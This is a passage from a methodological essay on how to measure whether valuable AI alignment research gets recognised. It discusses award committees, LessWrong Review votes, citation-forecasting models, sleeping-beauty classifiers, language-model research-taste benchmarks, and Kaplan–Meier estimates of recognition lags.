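Hill also explains why some researchers had come to believe that prizes and later citations were unrelated. The idea seems to come from a 2009 study by Bartneck and Hu, whose sample of 152 papers included only 12 winners. The winners had more citations on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 2018 study by Danielle Lee of 43,000 papers from 81 conferences found a large positive effect after controlling for other factors. A test of alignment research could easily repeat Bartneck and Hu's mistake, because a small set of important papers may show no clear relationship even when one exists.

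Judgements made after publication have given mixed results. Wainer and colleagues describe several studies of Faculty of 1000, a service in which experts recommend papers in the life sciences. About half of the recommended papers were among the most-cited tenth, but none of the 103 recommended ecology papers in one analysis were among the 11 most cited in their journals. The experts may have been wrong about these papers, or may have valued something that later authors had little reason to cite.

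Prizes awarded after many years depend less on guesswork. Dunaiski, Visser and Geldenhuys (2016), in *Evaluating paper and author ranking algorithms using impact and contribution awards*, collected 207 papers that had won prizes for high impact at 14 computer science conferences, usually 10 to 15 years after publication. Counting citations was the best way to rank these papers, but methods based on PageRank did better on a list of 129 important papers taken from Wikipedia.

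One explanation is that impact differs from importance. Dunaiski and colleagues say that citation counts measure a work's impact or popularity, which may not match its quality. Another explanation is that committees giving prizes for impact looked at citation counts when choosing winners.

### Judges who have seen the counts

Some award committees say that they consider citations. The *Test-of-Time Award* of ESA, a European algorithms conference, goes to papers published there 19 to 21 years earlier. Its committees mentioned citations in six of the ten rounds from 2015 to 2024. In 2022 the committee gave the winners' "excellent citation record" as one of its reasons. The committees of 2015, 2016 and 2023 gave much the same reason, and those of 2017 and 2020 mentioned citations when they described the winning papers.

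Starting from the most-cited papers is a sensible way to choose one that has stood the test of time, but it makes the award much less useful as a test of citations. Suppose a committee takes the 20 most-cited of 100 papers and picks 10 of them at random. On average, five of its choices will be among the 10 most cited. That is nearly as many as the six in the worked example, even though this committee never judged the papers.

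Considering only the 20 most cited papers also hides the most interesting failures of citation counts, just as a list of foundational papers does. Any paper the committee judged important outside the 10 most cited would rank between 11th and 20th.

A committee can reduce this problem by looking at every eligible paper. A reader replying to *Test of Time Awards* (2025), a blog post about the rules of ten such awards in computer science, said that nominations are quite random and often miss more deserving papers. The reader said that the committees of two leading theory conferences, STOC and FOCS, therefore consider all the plausible candidates from the specified years, and expected that most winners come from this search. The search is possible only because the rules limit the number of papers, and committee members may still look up citation counts.

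The rules can also exclude very late successes. Two of the ten awards accept papers only until they are 25 years old, so a paper that became important after 30 years could never win either. Anyone studying delay needs to read a committee's list of winners together with its rules, because a lack of winners older than 25 years may mean that no such paper was eligible.

### Judgements of alignment research

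Citations in alignment could be tested against three kinds of judgement, which differ in who judges, how much time has passed and whether the judges know which works are popular.

| Judgement | Who judges | Time since publication | Popularity visible to the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-of-time award | A small committee, usually for one conference | Usually at least 10 years | Yes, and some committees use it |
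| Expert survey | Researchers invited by the organiser | The organiser decides | The organiser can hide it, but experts may remember |
| LessWrong Review | Users of the site | One to two years | Yes |

Test-of-time awards are not yet much use for judging the importance of alignment papers. With a ten-year wait, an award in 2026 can only go to papers from 2016 or earlier, and most alignment research is newer than that. If NeurIPS follows the usual ten-year rule, the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences will first be eligible in 2027. Most of these awards also consider only papers from their own conference, which excludes forum posts and preprint-only papers.

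#### The LessWrong Review

The LessWrong Review is the most useful existing source because its voters have judged many alignment posts and the results are public. LessWrong has held it every winter since 2019, when users reviewed posts from 2018. A post needs at least two preliminary votes to enter a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. The final vote is quadratic, meaning that the number of points a vote uses rises roughly with the square of its strength, which discourages voters from putting a lot of weight on one post.

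This process leaves out most posts long before the final vote. Users published 5,330 posts in 2022, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 196 posts from 2024 had at least one review and a positive vote total. A post that nobody remembers can't get through the first stage, and such posts matter most to a study of neglect. The Review also comes too early to identify long delays. If people discover a post after four years, they can't enter it again.

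The first Review is the easiest to analyse. *2018 Review* reports that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. The median post received votes from 17 people. Two or three people casting a few moderately strong votes, or one person casting an exceptionally strong vote, could move a post about ten places. One user used 465 of the 500 available points to vote against a single post. The top of the ranking is probably reliable, but small differences in rank further down mean little.

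In the comments, readers compared the votes with each post's karma, its score from ordinary votes by readers. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. Even at the higher figure, karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in Review votes. One reader noticed that the relationship was fairly clear up to about 150 karma and much weaker above that, possibly because posts with high karma attract more votes just because they are prominent.

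The low correlation doesn't establish that karma is nearly useless, because two features of the comparison lowered it. Each post had few voters, which made the Review result noisy, and only nominated posts were included, which narrowed the range of quality. On the other hand, voters could see each post's karma and were more likely to have read the popular ones, which probably raised the correlation. Visibility also affected how many people voted on a post. Because of a design mistake, the posts appeared in a fixed order for the first half of the voting period, and 15% to 30% more people voted on those near the top.

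The ranking also depends on who votes. When the organisers counted only the votes of Alignment Forum users, the technical post "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?" rose into the top ten of the 75 posts. A study of alignment research would do better to use those specialist votes, although there are even fewer of them.

Later Reviews gave more weight to votes from users with high karma. In the 2023 Review, most long-term users had about eight or nine times the basic voting power, and a few had as much as 14 times, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. This may well produce better-informed results, but it gives the most influence to people whose own writing has been popular on the site.

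*Karma Police*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar comparison using a vote on the site's best posts of the previous ten years. The vote gave people much more time to reconsider posts, though it was not about alignment research. *Karma Police* compared the top 150 posts in the vote with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the site's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, but more than half of the 150 posts were missing from the 371.

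The number of missing posts is more informative than the correlation, which depends heavily on the invented karma rank of 1,000 that the calculation gave every missing post. It suggests that a popularity ranking can agree moderately well with a later vote and still leave out most of the posts that people came to value.

#### Links between posts

Pingbacks, the recorded links between posts, are closer to citations than karma is. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* ranks LessWrong posts by the number of links they received and by the combined karma of the posts that linked to them. One of the top entries, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", had 870 karma and 158 pingbacks. One commenter pointed out that the list would look quite different if it excluded authors' links to their own posts.

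Comparing these pingbacks with the votes for the 2022 posts would be partly circular, because the list was published in December 2023, during that Review, to help people find "hidden gems" to consider. The votes on posts from 2018 to 2021 are a safer test because they came before the list, though voters could still see the pingbacks under each post.

For a few works, Review rankings can be compared directly with academic citations. The introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization" came second in the *2019 Review*'s ranking by users with at least 1,000 karma, and the same work is available as a preprint. A researcher could collect the Review posts that are also papers, rank the papers by citations within each cohort, and list those on which the two rankings disagree. There may be too few papers for a meaningful correlation, but the disagreements would still be worth reading about.

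#### A survey designed for the purpose

A new expert survey would be the best test, because the organiser can choose a whole cohort and hide the citation counts. For example, 20 researchers could each read 20 papers from a cohort of 200, so that two people read every paper. If about a tenth of the papers are important, the cohort would contain around 20 important ones, enough to see whether a few or most of them have low citation counts.

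The organiser should remove authors' names and ask readers whether they already knew each paper, since famous papers are easy to recognise even without names. The organiser can then repeat the comparison using only judgements from readers who didn't know the paper. The readers should also come from different schools of thought. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a whole line of research is useful, so the judgements of a panel from one school might mostly reflect how popular that school's topics are.

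### The case for and against citations

The best argument for citations is that they combine the choices of many people. Three people may choose a test-of-time award, and 17 may vote on a post in the LessWrong Review, but hundreds of authors may cite an important paper. Each was writing about something else and decided that the paper was relevant. Their mistakes will largely cancel out if they are mostly independent, as when many people guess a weight. Citations also cover papers that no committee has considered, and they have dates, so they can show when a paper began to get attention as well as how much it got.

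Evidence from other fields supports this argument. Nearly all the physics milestones were in the top 10%, and best-paper committees, which chose before later citations existed, often picked papers that went on to receive many. The second result is hard to explain unless citations and expert judgement both reflect something about the papers, although publicity from the prizes may have contributed.

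But citing authors don't choose their references fully independently, because they may copy them from earlier papers, as in Simkin and Roychowdhury's model. A hundred authors who copied the same reference provide much less evidence of a paper's importance than a hundred who found the paper for themselves.

Critics, including Riedel and Deibel, answer that citations measure discussion. A paper can cause a lot of discussion because it is useful, provocative or wrong. In *Ranking in evolving complex networks*, Liao, Mariani and colleagues (2017) note that ranking methods usually treat a link as an endorsement, and that this isn't always true.

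Criticism can also reduce its own citations. If a careful experiment shows that a popular alignment method fails, researchers may stop working on the method, leaving few people to cite the experiment. The experiment could save the field years of wasted effort and still look unimportant by citation count. Even prize-winning papers can go uncited. Wainer and colleagues mention a study of civil engineering awards in which 24.5% of the winning papers had no citations. Its authors took this as a reason not to rely on citation counts.

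These objections weaken conclusions about rarely cited papers more than conclusions about highly cited ones. When a paper has many more citations than others of its age, people have evidently found it worth mentioning, and reading a sample of the citing sentences will show whether they used it or attacked it. A paper with hardly any citations has almost no such sentences to read, so someone has to judge the paper itself.

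Neither kind of count shows whether a paper's results are correct. A 2026 pilot study checked 10 alignment papers for independent verification and found none. That sample is far too small to give a reliable rate. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers had been independently verified, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about 6% of the time. A random sample of 50 would be much more informative, because it would include at least one verified paper about 95% of the time even if only 6% of all alignment papers had been verified.

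## Predicting later importance from early signals

Awards and retrospective votes come years after publication, too late for someone deciding what to read or fund this year. That person has to rely on the paper's first few years of citations or on the paper itself. Forecasts from early citations work fairly well for papers that are already being cited, but badly for neglected ones. Reading the paper could identify neglected work, but there is little evidence so far that language models can do this, and experts often disagree.

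### A formula for a paper's citations

The best-known forecasting model comes from Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. They assume that papers with many citations attract more, that interest in any paper eventually fades, and that papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them for whatever reason. Together these assumptions give the number of citations a paper has collected by time *t*:

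$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

*m* is the average number of references in a paper, which they set to 30 throughout, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as *t* grows. The other three parameters vary by paper. Relative fitness, λ, is a paper's fitness compared with that of other papers. Immediacy, μ, determines when its citations peak, and despite the name, a higher value means a later peak. Longevity, σ, determines how slowly its citations decline.

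After a very long time Φ reaches 1, so the predicted lifetime total is

$$c_\infty = m\left(e^{\lambda}-1\right)$$

This total depends only on λ and rises steeply with it. A λ of 1 gives 51.5 citations, 2 gives 192 and 3 gives 573, so a modest error in λ causes a large error in the forecast.

For one physics paper, Wang, Song and Barabási obtained λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. The value of μ only makes sense if *t* is in days, since $e^{7.38}$ is about 1,600 days, or 4.4 years. Five years is 1,826 days, and the natural logarithm of 1,826 is 7.51. Subtracting 7.38 and dividing by 1.2 gives 0.108, for which Φ is 0.543. Multiplying by 2.87 gives 1.56, and the formula then gives about 113 citations. The same steps give the rest of the curve:

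| Age in years | Citations so far, according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 113 |
| 10 | 231 |
| 20 | 364 |
| 30 | 422 |
| Lifetime | 499 |

In the model, two papers with the same λ end up with the same total number of citations, however quickly they are cited at first. To test this, Wang, Song and Barabási took papers with a λ of about 1 from two biology-heavy journals and one physics journal. Their citation counts differed in the first few years and had largely converged by year 20. But λ determines the final total, so if they estimated it from the same twenty years of citations, choosing papers with similar λ partly guaranteed the convergence.

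### How well the formula forecast

Wang, Song and Barabási's main test used 4,492 papers from the *Physical Review* journals of the 1960s. They fitted the three numbers to each paper's early citation record and compared the forecast with its citation count 30 years after publication. The true count was within two standard deviations of the forecast for 93.5% of the papers. The main text gives this figure for five years of early data, but a figure caption gives it for ten. With three older growth models, the true count was more than two standard deviations above the forecast for over half the papers.

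The 93.5% figure shows that the model's uncertainty estimates were about right, but not that its forecasts were close. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should be within two standard deviations no matter how wide that range is.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* and found that the forecasts were worse overall than using a paper's short-term citations as the estimate of its long-term ones. For 14.75% of papers, the fit produced a λ above 10 and a μ above 5. A λ of 10 implies about 660,000 lifetime citations. A μ of 5, with time measured in years as it must be here, puts the middle of the paper's ageing curve about 150 years after publication.

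The model's creators replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that overfitting caused these errors, that standard methods can prevent it, and that their model beat the simple approach even without them. Shen, Wang and colleagues developed one such method in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (2014). It starts from a prior, an assumption about how fitness varies across all papers, and departs from it only as far as a paper's own citations justify.

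Forecasts made without the prior were good for most papers but wildly wrong for a handful. Adding the prior gave an average error of about 8% for 1960s physics papers over the ten years following a ten-year training period. That error is a percentage of total citations, including those from the training period, so the percentage error on the new citations must have been larger. Both sides of the dispute seem partly right, because the original method gave absurd forecasts for some papers, but adding a prior is a routine remedy.

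In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) raise a more basic doubt about models of this kind, which they think will very probably fail on papers that end up highly cited. They followed 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968 for fifty years, and the ones that ended up highly cited had not looked distinctive in their first ten years.

### Why a quiet start leads to a forecast of obscurity

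The 4,492 papers in the main test all had at least 10 citations in their first five years, and Shen and colleagues required more than 10. Both tests therefore excluded papers with few early citations, which are the ones that matter for delayed recognition.

The formula does especially badly on papers that have no citations yet. Shen and colleagues point out that the best-fitting fitness for such a paper is zero, so the formula forecasts that it will never be cited. Using a prior raises the forecast only slightly. They estimated one for 1960s papers in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, a prestigious journal. If we put that prior into their formula, it predicts about four citations over the remaining lifetime of an uncited paper halfway along its ageing curve.

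A couple of early citations hardly help, because very different futures fit them equally well. Here are two invented papers that both follow the 2013 formula exactly, with time in years:

| | Paper that stays obscure | Paper that rises late |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fitness, λ | 0.103 | 3 |
| Middle of the ageing curve, $e^{\mu}$ | 3 years | 20 years |
| Longevity, σ | 1 | 0.7 |
| Citations after 5 years | 2 | 2 |
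| Citations after 20 years | 3 | 104 |
| Lifetime citations | 3 | 573 |

Two citations are too few to estimate three parameters with any fitting method. A fit without a prior may produce an enormous λ, the problem that Wang, Mei and Hicks reported. A prior makes high values of λ unlikely unless the citations support them, so it prevents absurdly high forecasts by biasing them towards low citation counts.

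Van Raan and Winnink estimate that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. A forecaster who always predicts obscurity for such papers will be right about 99.9% of the time but will never find a sleeping beauty, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

A late rise in citations can also depend on events outside a paper's citation record. Wang, Song and Barabási acknowledge that their model can't account for cases like Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs, which became highly cited four decades later, when network science emerged. Ke and colleagues made the same criticism of all the citation models available in 2015.

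*Community-centric modeling of citation dynamics explains collective citation patterns* (Kojaku, Mahari and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer model that deals with part of this problem. The model places every paper in a space of topics, and new papers mostly cite older ones near them. A paper in an empty region gets few citations until other researchers move there, sometimes decades later. Simulations closely matched how common sleeping beauties are in science, patents and American court decisions, while two older models produced too few.

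The new model also picked out the most-cited tenth of papers better than older models. However, Kojaku and colleagues tested the forecasts only on papers that had at least 15 citations after about five years. The model also places each simulated future paper near a randomly chosen existing one. It can therefore explain why sleeping beauties exist, but it can't predict which neglected paper will become one.

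One signal worth trying is the number of new papers on the same topic as a neglected paper, whether or not they cite it. If an ignored alignment post from 2018 describes a problem that fifty papers a year now discuss, the post is probably worth rereading. Kojaku and colleagues placed papers using citations, which provide little information about a paper that has none, but they suggest using the text as well.

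### Common trajectory shapes in computer science

The 2013 model gives every paper a single rise and decline. Chakraborty, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *On the Categorization of Scientific Citation Profiles in Computer Science*, found that many papers don't follow that pattern. They took papers with at least ten years of citations from a collection of 1.5 million and smoothed each trajectory with a five-year average. They then counted the peaks that reached at least 75% of the paper's highest point.

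| Shape of the trajectory | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| One peak within five years (but after the first), then a decline | 25.2% |
| Several peaks | 23.5% |
| Few citations at first, one peak after at least five years, then a decline | 3.7% |
| A peak in the year after publication, then a steady decline | 1.6% |
| A steady rise | 1.2% |
| Too few citations to classify | 44.8% |

Papers with a late peak or a steady rise were the most likely to reach the highest range of total citations. They were mostly journal papers (60% of the late peaks and 75% of the steady rises), while 64% of the papers with one early peak came from conferences. Alignment researchers publish a lot at conferences, so early peaks might be more common in their field, although the difference could come from the kind of work people send to each venue.

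The 3.7% figure is a poor estimate of the share of sleeping beauties because a paper counts as late if it peaks after six years, which is a very mild delay. The figure also leaves out papers with ten or fewer citations in their first ten years, which were grouped as having too few to classify. A paper cited once a year for a decade and hundreds of times afterwards would be in that group. When Chakraborty and colleagues looked again 15 and 20 years after publication, papers in the group had quite often become steady risers.

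### Spotting sleeping beauties early

*Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017, *Scientometrics*) was a later attempt to detect sleeping beauties in advance. It started with 178,383 papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011, and defined a sleeping beauty as a paper whose smoothed yearly citations stayed below 20% of their eventual peak for the first ten years. It found 5,086 of them, or 2.85%. None of these had more than 50 citations in those ten years.

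This definition is fairly loose compared with van Raan's, but looser ones exist. When Dey and colleagues applied two other published methods to the same papers, one identified 38,570 sleeping beauties and the other identified 169,209, or 95% of the collection.

Sleeping beauties were more common in theoretical work, making up about 0.69% of all papers in algorithms and theory, compared with 0.23% in machine learning and pattern recognition and 0.21% in artificial intelligence. This fits the earlier evidence that mathematical papers take longer to get their first citation, and is another reason to be patient with theoretical alignment research.

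Dey and colleagues then trained a standard classifier to separate 2,300 sleeping beauties from 2,300 other papers. It used 14 facts about each paper, including the number of authors, how often those authors had been cited, the type of venue and the range of fields citing the paper so far. The range of citing fields was the most informative. The classifier found 1,046 of the 2,300 sleeping beauties (a recall of 0.45). It also wrongly selected 380 other papers, so 73% of the papers it selected were sleeping beauties (a precision of 0.73).

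The precision is this high only because half the papers in the test were sleeping beauties. In a real field nearly all papers are not, so there are many more chances to select one wrongly. The classifier wrongly selected 380 of 2,300, or about 16.5%. If we assume that this rate and the recall stay the same, we can work out what would happen in a field of 1,000 papers:

| Collection | Sleeping beauties | Found | Missed | Wrongly selected | Precision |
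|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test by Dey and colleagues | 2,300 | 1,046 | 1,254 | 380 | 73% |
| 1,000 papers, 3% sleeping beauties | 30 | 14 | 16 | 160 | 8% |
| 1,000 papers, 0.1% sleeping beauties | 1 | 0.45 on average | 0.55 on average | 165 | 0.3% |

The middle row is close to the share that Dey and colleagues found, and the last row uses van Raan and Winnink's one in a thousand. The selection still has some value in the middle row, where someone who read all 174 selected papers would find 14 sleeping beauties, compared with about five in 174 papers picked at random. In the last row, the reader would have to read about 165 papers for a 45% chance of finding the only sleeping beauty. That might be worthwhile if a quick look at each paper is enough, but it would be a bad way to decide which papers to fund.

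The classifier would probably perform worse than this on newly published papers. Dey and colleagues describe the result as identification immediately after publication, but the papers came out between 1960 and 1980 and the classifier judged all of them as of 1980, so it could use twenty years of citations for a 1960 paper. When it judged the same papers as of 1995, precision rose to 0.80 and recall to 0.65.

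The comparison papers had all eventually received at least 20 citations too, so the classifier never had to distinguish future sleeping beauties from papers that would never be cited much, which is the main difficulty in practice. It was also trained on thousands of known sleeping beauties, while alignment research may have hardly any.

### Judging the work itself

If a neglected paper's citations contain so little information, the alternative is to read the paper. Experts can't read everything, so it would be very useful if language models could judge research well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this on proposals for empirical AI safety research, which covers much of alignment. A model sees two proposals and must choose the one that experienced safety researchers preferred.

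Baig and colleagues had a language model write the proposals in response to questions based mostly on real ones from a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final 92 pairs of proposals include only those whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers said they were strongly confident in their judgements.

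The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The human figure is approximate because different people often scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing. A score of 60% is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If twenty models were all guessing independently, the best of them would reach that score about half the time, so even the top score may not reflect real judgement.

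Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI evidently doesn't guarantee progress on this task. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough opportunity to think, because the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

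Before discussion, and without the later filtering, researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time. If experts' first impressions differ this often, whether a good paper gets early attention or delayed recognition may depend a lot on who happens to read it.

A model that matched the experts perfectly might still fail to find neglected work. The labels in TASTE record what researchers thought in 2026 about proposals that nobody had carried out, so they are not evidence of later importance. Most researchers overlook a sleeping beauty when it appears, and a model trained to agree with them could easily learn to overlook it too. This matters less when researchers ignored a paper only because they never came across it, since they might otherwise have rated it highly.

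### Predicting citations from text

Researchers can avoid relying on present opinion by asking a model to predict what happens to a paper later. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, introduces TastyBench, which tests whether language models can predict which research will do well. The test ranks papers by citation velocity, the slope of a straight line through a paper's citation total over time. The post concludes that the models' research taste is not superhuman.

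Citation velocity can be measured without expert judgment, but the result depends on the period chosen. Suppose one paper gets 10 citations a year for five years and then none, while another gets none for five years and then 40 a year. Their velocities are 10 and 0 citations a year over the first five years, but 5 and 20 over the first ten. A model rewarded for predicting velocity over the first few years would learn to reject the late-recognized papers that a study of delay is meant to find.

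Language models used to predict a paper's influence may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome. For example, text from 2025 contains many references to the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. If a model trained on that text predicts from the abstract that the paper will be influential, it may simply be recalling those references. Removing the title and authors won't solve this, because the model can still identify the paper by its method.

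The cleanest protection against a model having already seen the papers is to use only those released after its training data ended. *Idea2Plan* (2025) does this with 200 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, all released after the training cut-offs of the major models. It tests whether models can turn an idea into a research plan, and the same protection would work for predicting citations. But this approach rules out studying long delays. If a model's training data end in mid-2025, then in December 2026 the oldest papers it hasn't seen have only about a year and a half of citations.

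Older models are one way around this. A researcher could have a model whose training data ended in 2020 judge papers from 2021, then compare its choices with five years of citations. But its judgement would be much weaker than a current model's, so a poor result would be weak evidence about what current models can do.

For papers that came out before the cut-off, a researcher can at least check how much a model has memorized. In the discussion under *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a commenter called djr suggests giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking for as many details as possible. Asking the same of an older model that can't have seen the paper shows how much can be guessed from the title alone. For citation forecasts, it would make sense to ask about the paper's reputation too, since a model may have learned that a method became popular without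 memorizing the paper that introduced it.

The most convincing test would take years but very little work. A researcher could ask several current models to rank all of this year's alignment papers, publish the rankings now, and compare them with citations and new expert surveys in 2031 and 2036. The most important papers to follow after 2031 would be those that the models had ranked highly but hardly anyone had cited by then.

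## Estimating how quickly the field recognises valuable work

A work's recognition lag is the time from its first public appearance until it meets a stated test of recognition. A researcher can estimate how quickly alignment researchers notice good work from the lags of many valuable works. The main difficulty is that some of these works won't have met the test yet. Leaving them out makes the field look quicker than it is, so the estimate has to include them. It is most useful when expressed as the share of valuable works that remain unrecognised at each age.

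The list of valuable works should come from people who judged whole cohorts of papers, including uncited ones, because a list of famous works would leave out valuable papers the field has not yet recognised.

### Two tests of recognition

A work counts as recognised under a citation test when its total citations first place it in the top tenth of its cohort, and under a judgement test when it first receives a positive retrospective judgement, such as an award, a high rank in the LessWrong Review or a favourable expert survey.

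The citation test is unreliable in the first year or two, when counts are tiny. Suppose that after a year, 80 of a cohort's 100 papers have no citations, 15 have one and 5 have more. The last five places in the top tenth must then come from 15 tied papers, and a single citation can move a paper in or out. It's safer to count a work only if it stays in the top tenth for, say, two years running. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), which measures how long Wikipedia's editors take to deal with citations of retracted papers, similarly counts the removal of a citation only if the removal lasts.

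The top tenth also has a fixed number of places. If 20 of the 100 papers are valuable, at least 10 of them must be outside it at any time, however well readers judge them.

The judgement test depends on when somebody records a judgement. In November 2016 Paul Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment", a blog post about aligning advanced AI built without any fundamentally new ideas. Exactly ten years later, Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, called it a foundational text. If that were the earliest recorded judgement, the post's lag would be ten years. But Morgan S also credits the post with starting what became the standard way of thinking in the field, so other researchers must have valued it much earlier. The LessWrong Review couldn't have recorded that earlier recognition, because it began with posts from 2018. Lags under the judgement test will tend to cluster at the ages at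 which judges consider work, which is one to two years for the Review and ten or more for most test-of-time awards.

The two tests can therefore disagree in either direction. A method that engineers use without writing papers may win an award but never reach the top tenth by citations, and a paper may be highly cited for years before anyone holds a vote. Patents provide a similar comparison in other sciences. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) compared the year of first patent citation with the awakening year for 99 papers with delayed recognition. The patent citation came first for 69 papers, in the same year for 5 and later for 25. This shows that two reasonable tests can give very different recognition dates for the same paper, so a study should report both lags instead of combining them. The comparison doesn't show how often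 inventors notice neglected research in general, because all 99 papers had patent citations.

The judgement that put a work on the list can't also count as its recognition. If a panel in 2026 names ten valuable works and its verdict passes the judgement test, all ten count as recognised by 2026 and the study can't find any neglected ones. Only earlier judgements by people outside the panel should count.

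### Including the works that are still unrecognised

Suppose a panel has identified ten valuable works from several years. Four gained recognition, at ages 1, 2, 2 and 5. The other six are still unrecognised at ages 3, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 7. These six are censored, meaning we know only that their lags exceed their present ages.

The four recognised works have an average lag of 2.5 years, which is far too low as an estimate for all ten. Even if the other six gained recognition tomorrow, the average for the ten would be 4 years. The true average must be higher than that, and it is undefined if some works never gain recognition.

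The usual solution is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) uses it to study how long scientists keep publishing. It treats leaving science as the event and marks authors who published in 2019 or later as censored because they hadn't clearly left. For recognition lags, the event is a paper's recognition, and "survival" means remaining unrecognised.

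The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unrecognised after age *t* is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of works that gain recognition at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that reached that age under observation and were still unrecognised just before it.

| Age | Unrecognised works under observation | Works that gain recognition | Share that stay unrecognised | Estimated share unrecognised so far |
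|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 52.5% |

Seven works are still unrecognised after age 2, but three of them have only reached ages 3, 3 and 4, so four are under observation at age 5. One of those four gains recognition at that age, so the estimated share still unrecognised falls from 70% to three quarters of that, or 52.5%.

The median lag is the age at which the estimated share falls to half. The share stays at 52.5% until the data end at age 7, so the median hasn't been reached. The typical lag is therefore probably more than seven years, whereas the estimate from the four recognised works alone was two and a half.

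Two simpler ways of estimating the share of works still unrecognised at age 5 are biased. Counting the three youngest works as unrecognised gives 60%, which is too high because they might still gain recognition by that age. Dropping them gives 3 out of 7, or 43%, which is too low because a young work then stays in the sample only if it was recognised early.

Ten works is a very small sample, though. A common formula for the uncertainty gives a range from about 15% to 80%, and the single recognition at age 5 lowered the estimate by 17.5 percentage points. A study needs many more works before small differences between estimates are meaningful.

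#### What the estimate assumes

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that censored works are as likely to be recognised later as works of the same age that are still under observation. In the example, it assumes that the works that have reached only ages 3, 3 and 4 are as likely to be recognised by age 5 as the older works that were still unrecognised at those ages.

Fast field growth could easily break this assumption, because works with short histories come from the newest cohorts. For example, when 2022 papers reached age 3, the main machine learning conferences were publishing over 15 times as many safety papers that might cite them as when 2019 papers reached that age.

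The error could go either way. With more citations in circulation, the ranking within a cohort settles sooner, so newer works may reach the top tenth at an earlier age. But awards may not multiply as fast as papers, and newer works would then wait longer for a judgement. The share still unrecognised at age 5 will be 30% if all three of the youngest works in the example gain recognition by then, and 60% if none do. These two extremes are worth publishing beside the 52.5% because they don't depend on the assumption.

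Another remedy is to estimate each cohort separately. Works from the same year have the same age when the data end, so the estimate is the share still unrecognised and requires no guess about younger works. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* groups scientists by the year of their first publication. In alignment, however, a single year may contain only a few works that a panel considers valuable. A compromise is to compare the estimates for older and newer cohorts up to the age both have reached, and to pool the cohorts only if the estimates look similar.

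### What the patterns could mean

Researchers who compare lags across cohorts and communities will find patterns with obvious explanations that may be wrong.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lags in newer cohorts | Researchers notice good work sooner | Only the quick successes have had time to happen, or there are more references to go round | Compare cohorts at the same age, with unrecognised works included |
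| Fast recognition inside one community only | Other communities overlook the work | The work has little to offer them, or the database covers their papers badly | Ask readers in the other communities whether it bears on their questions, and check a sample of their reference lists |
| Late rises clustered in one year | An event or influential paper revived older work | The literature or the database grew that year | See whether the rises remain after field normalisation, and whether ordinary papers rose too |
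| Early peaks that fade | The field overrated the work | Authors now cite a survey or successor, or use the idea without a reference | Search recent papers for the idea by name |
| Valuable works never cited | The field missed them | Chance, use outside papers, missing data or a mistaken panel | Search forums and software for uses, and ask a second panel |

The shorter lags in newer cohorts are easy to misread, because they can appear even when the field recognises work no faster than before. Suppose every cohort contains four valuable works with lags of 1, 3, 5 and 7 years. By 2026, the field has recognised all four works from 2018, with an average lag of 4 years. It has recognised only the first two from 2022, so the average for that cohort is 2 years.

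Citations can also become easier to get. *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) proposes that a paper's chance of an early first citation depends simply on how many articles came out that year and how many references authors made over the following two years. If references multiply faster than papers, first citations will come sooner even if authors choose what to cite no more carefully than before. This mainly affects tests with a fixed threshold, such as a first or tenth citation. It affects tests of whether a paper ranks in the top tenth of its cohort less, because every paper in the cohort benefits.

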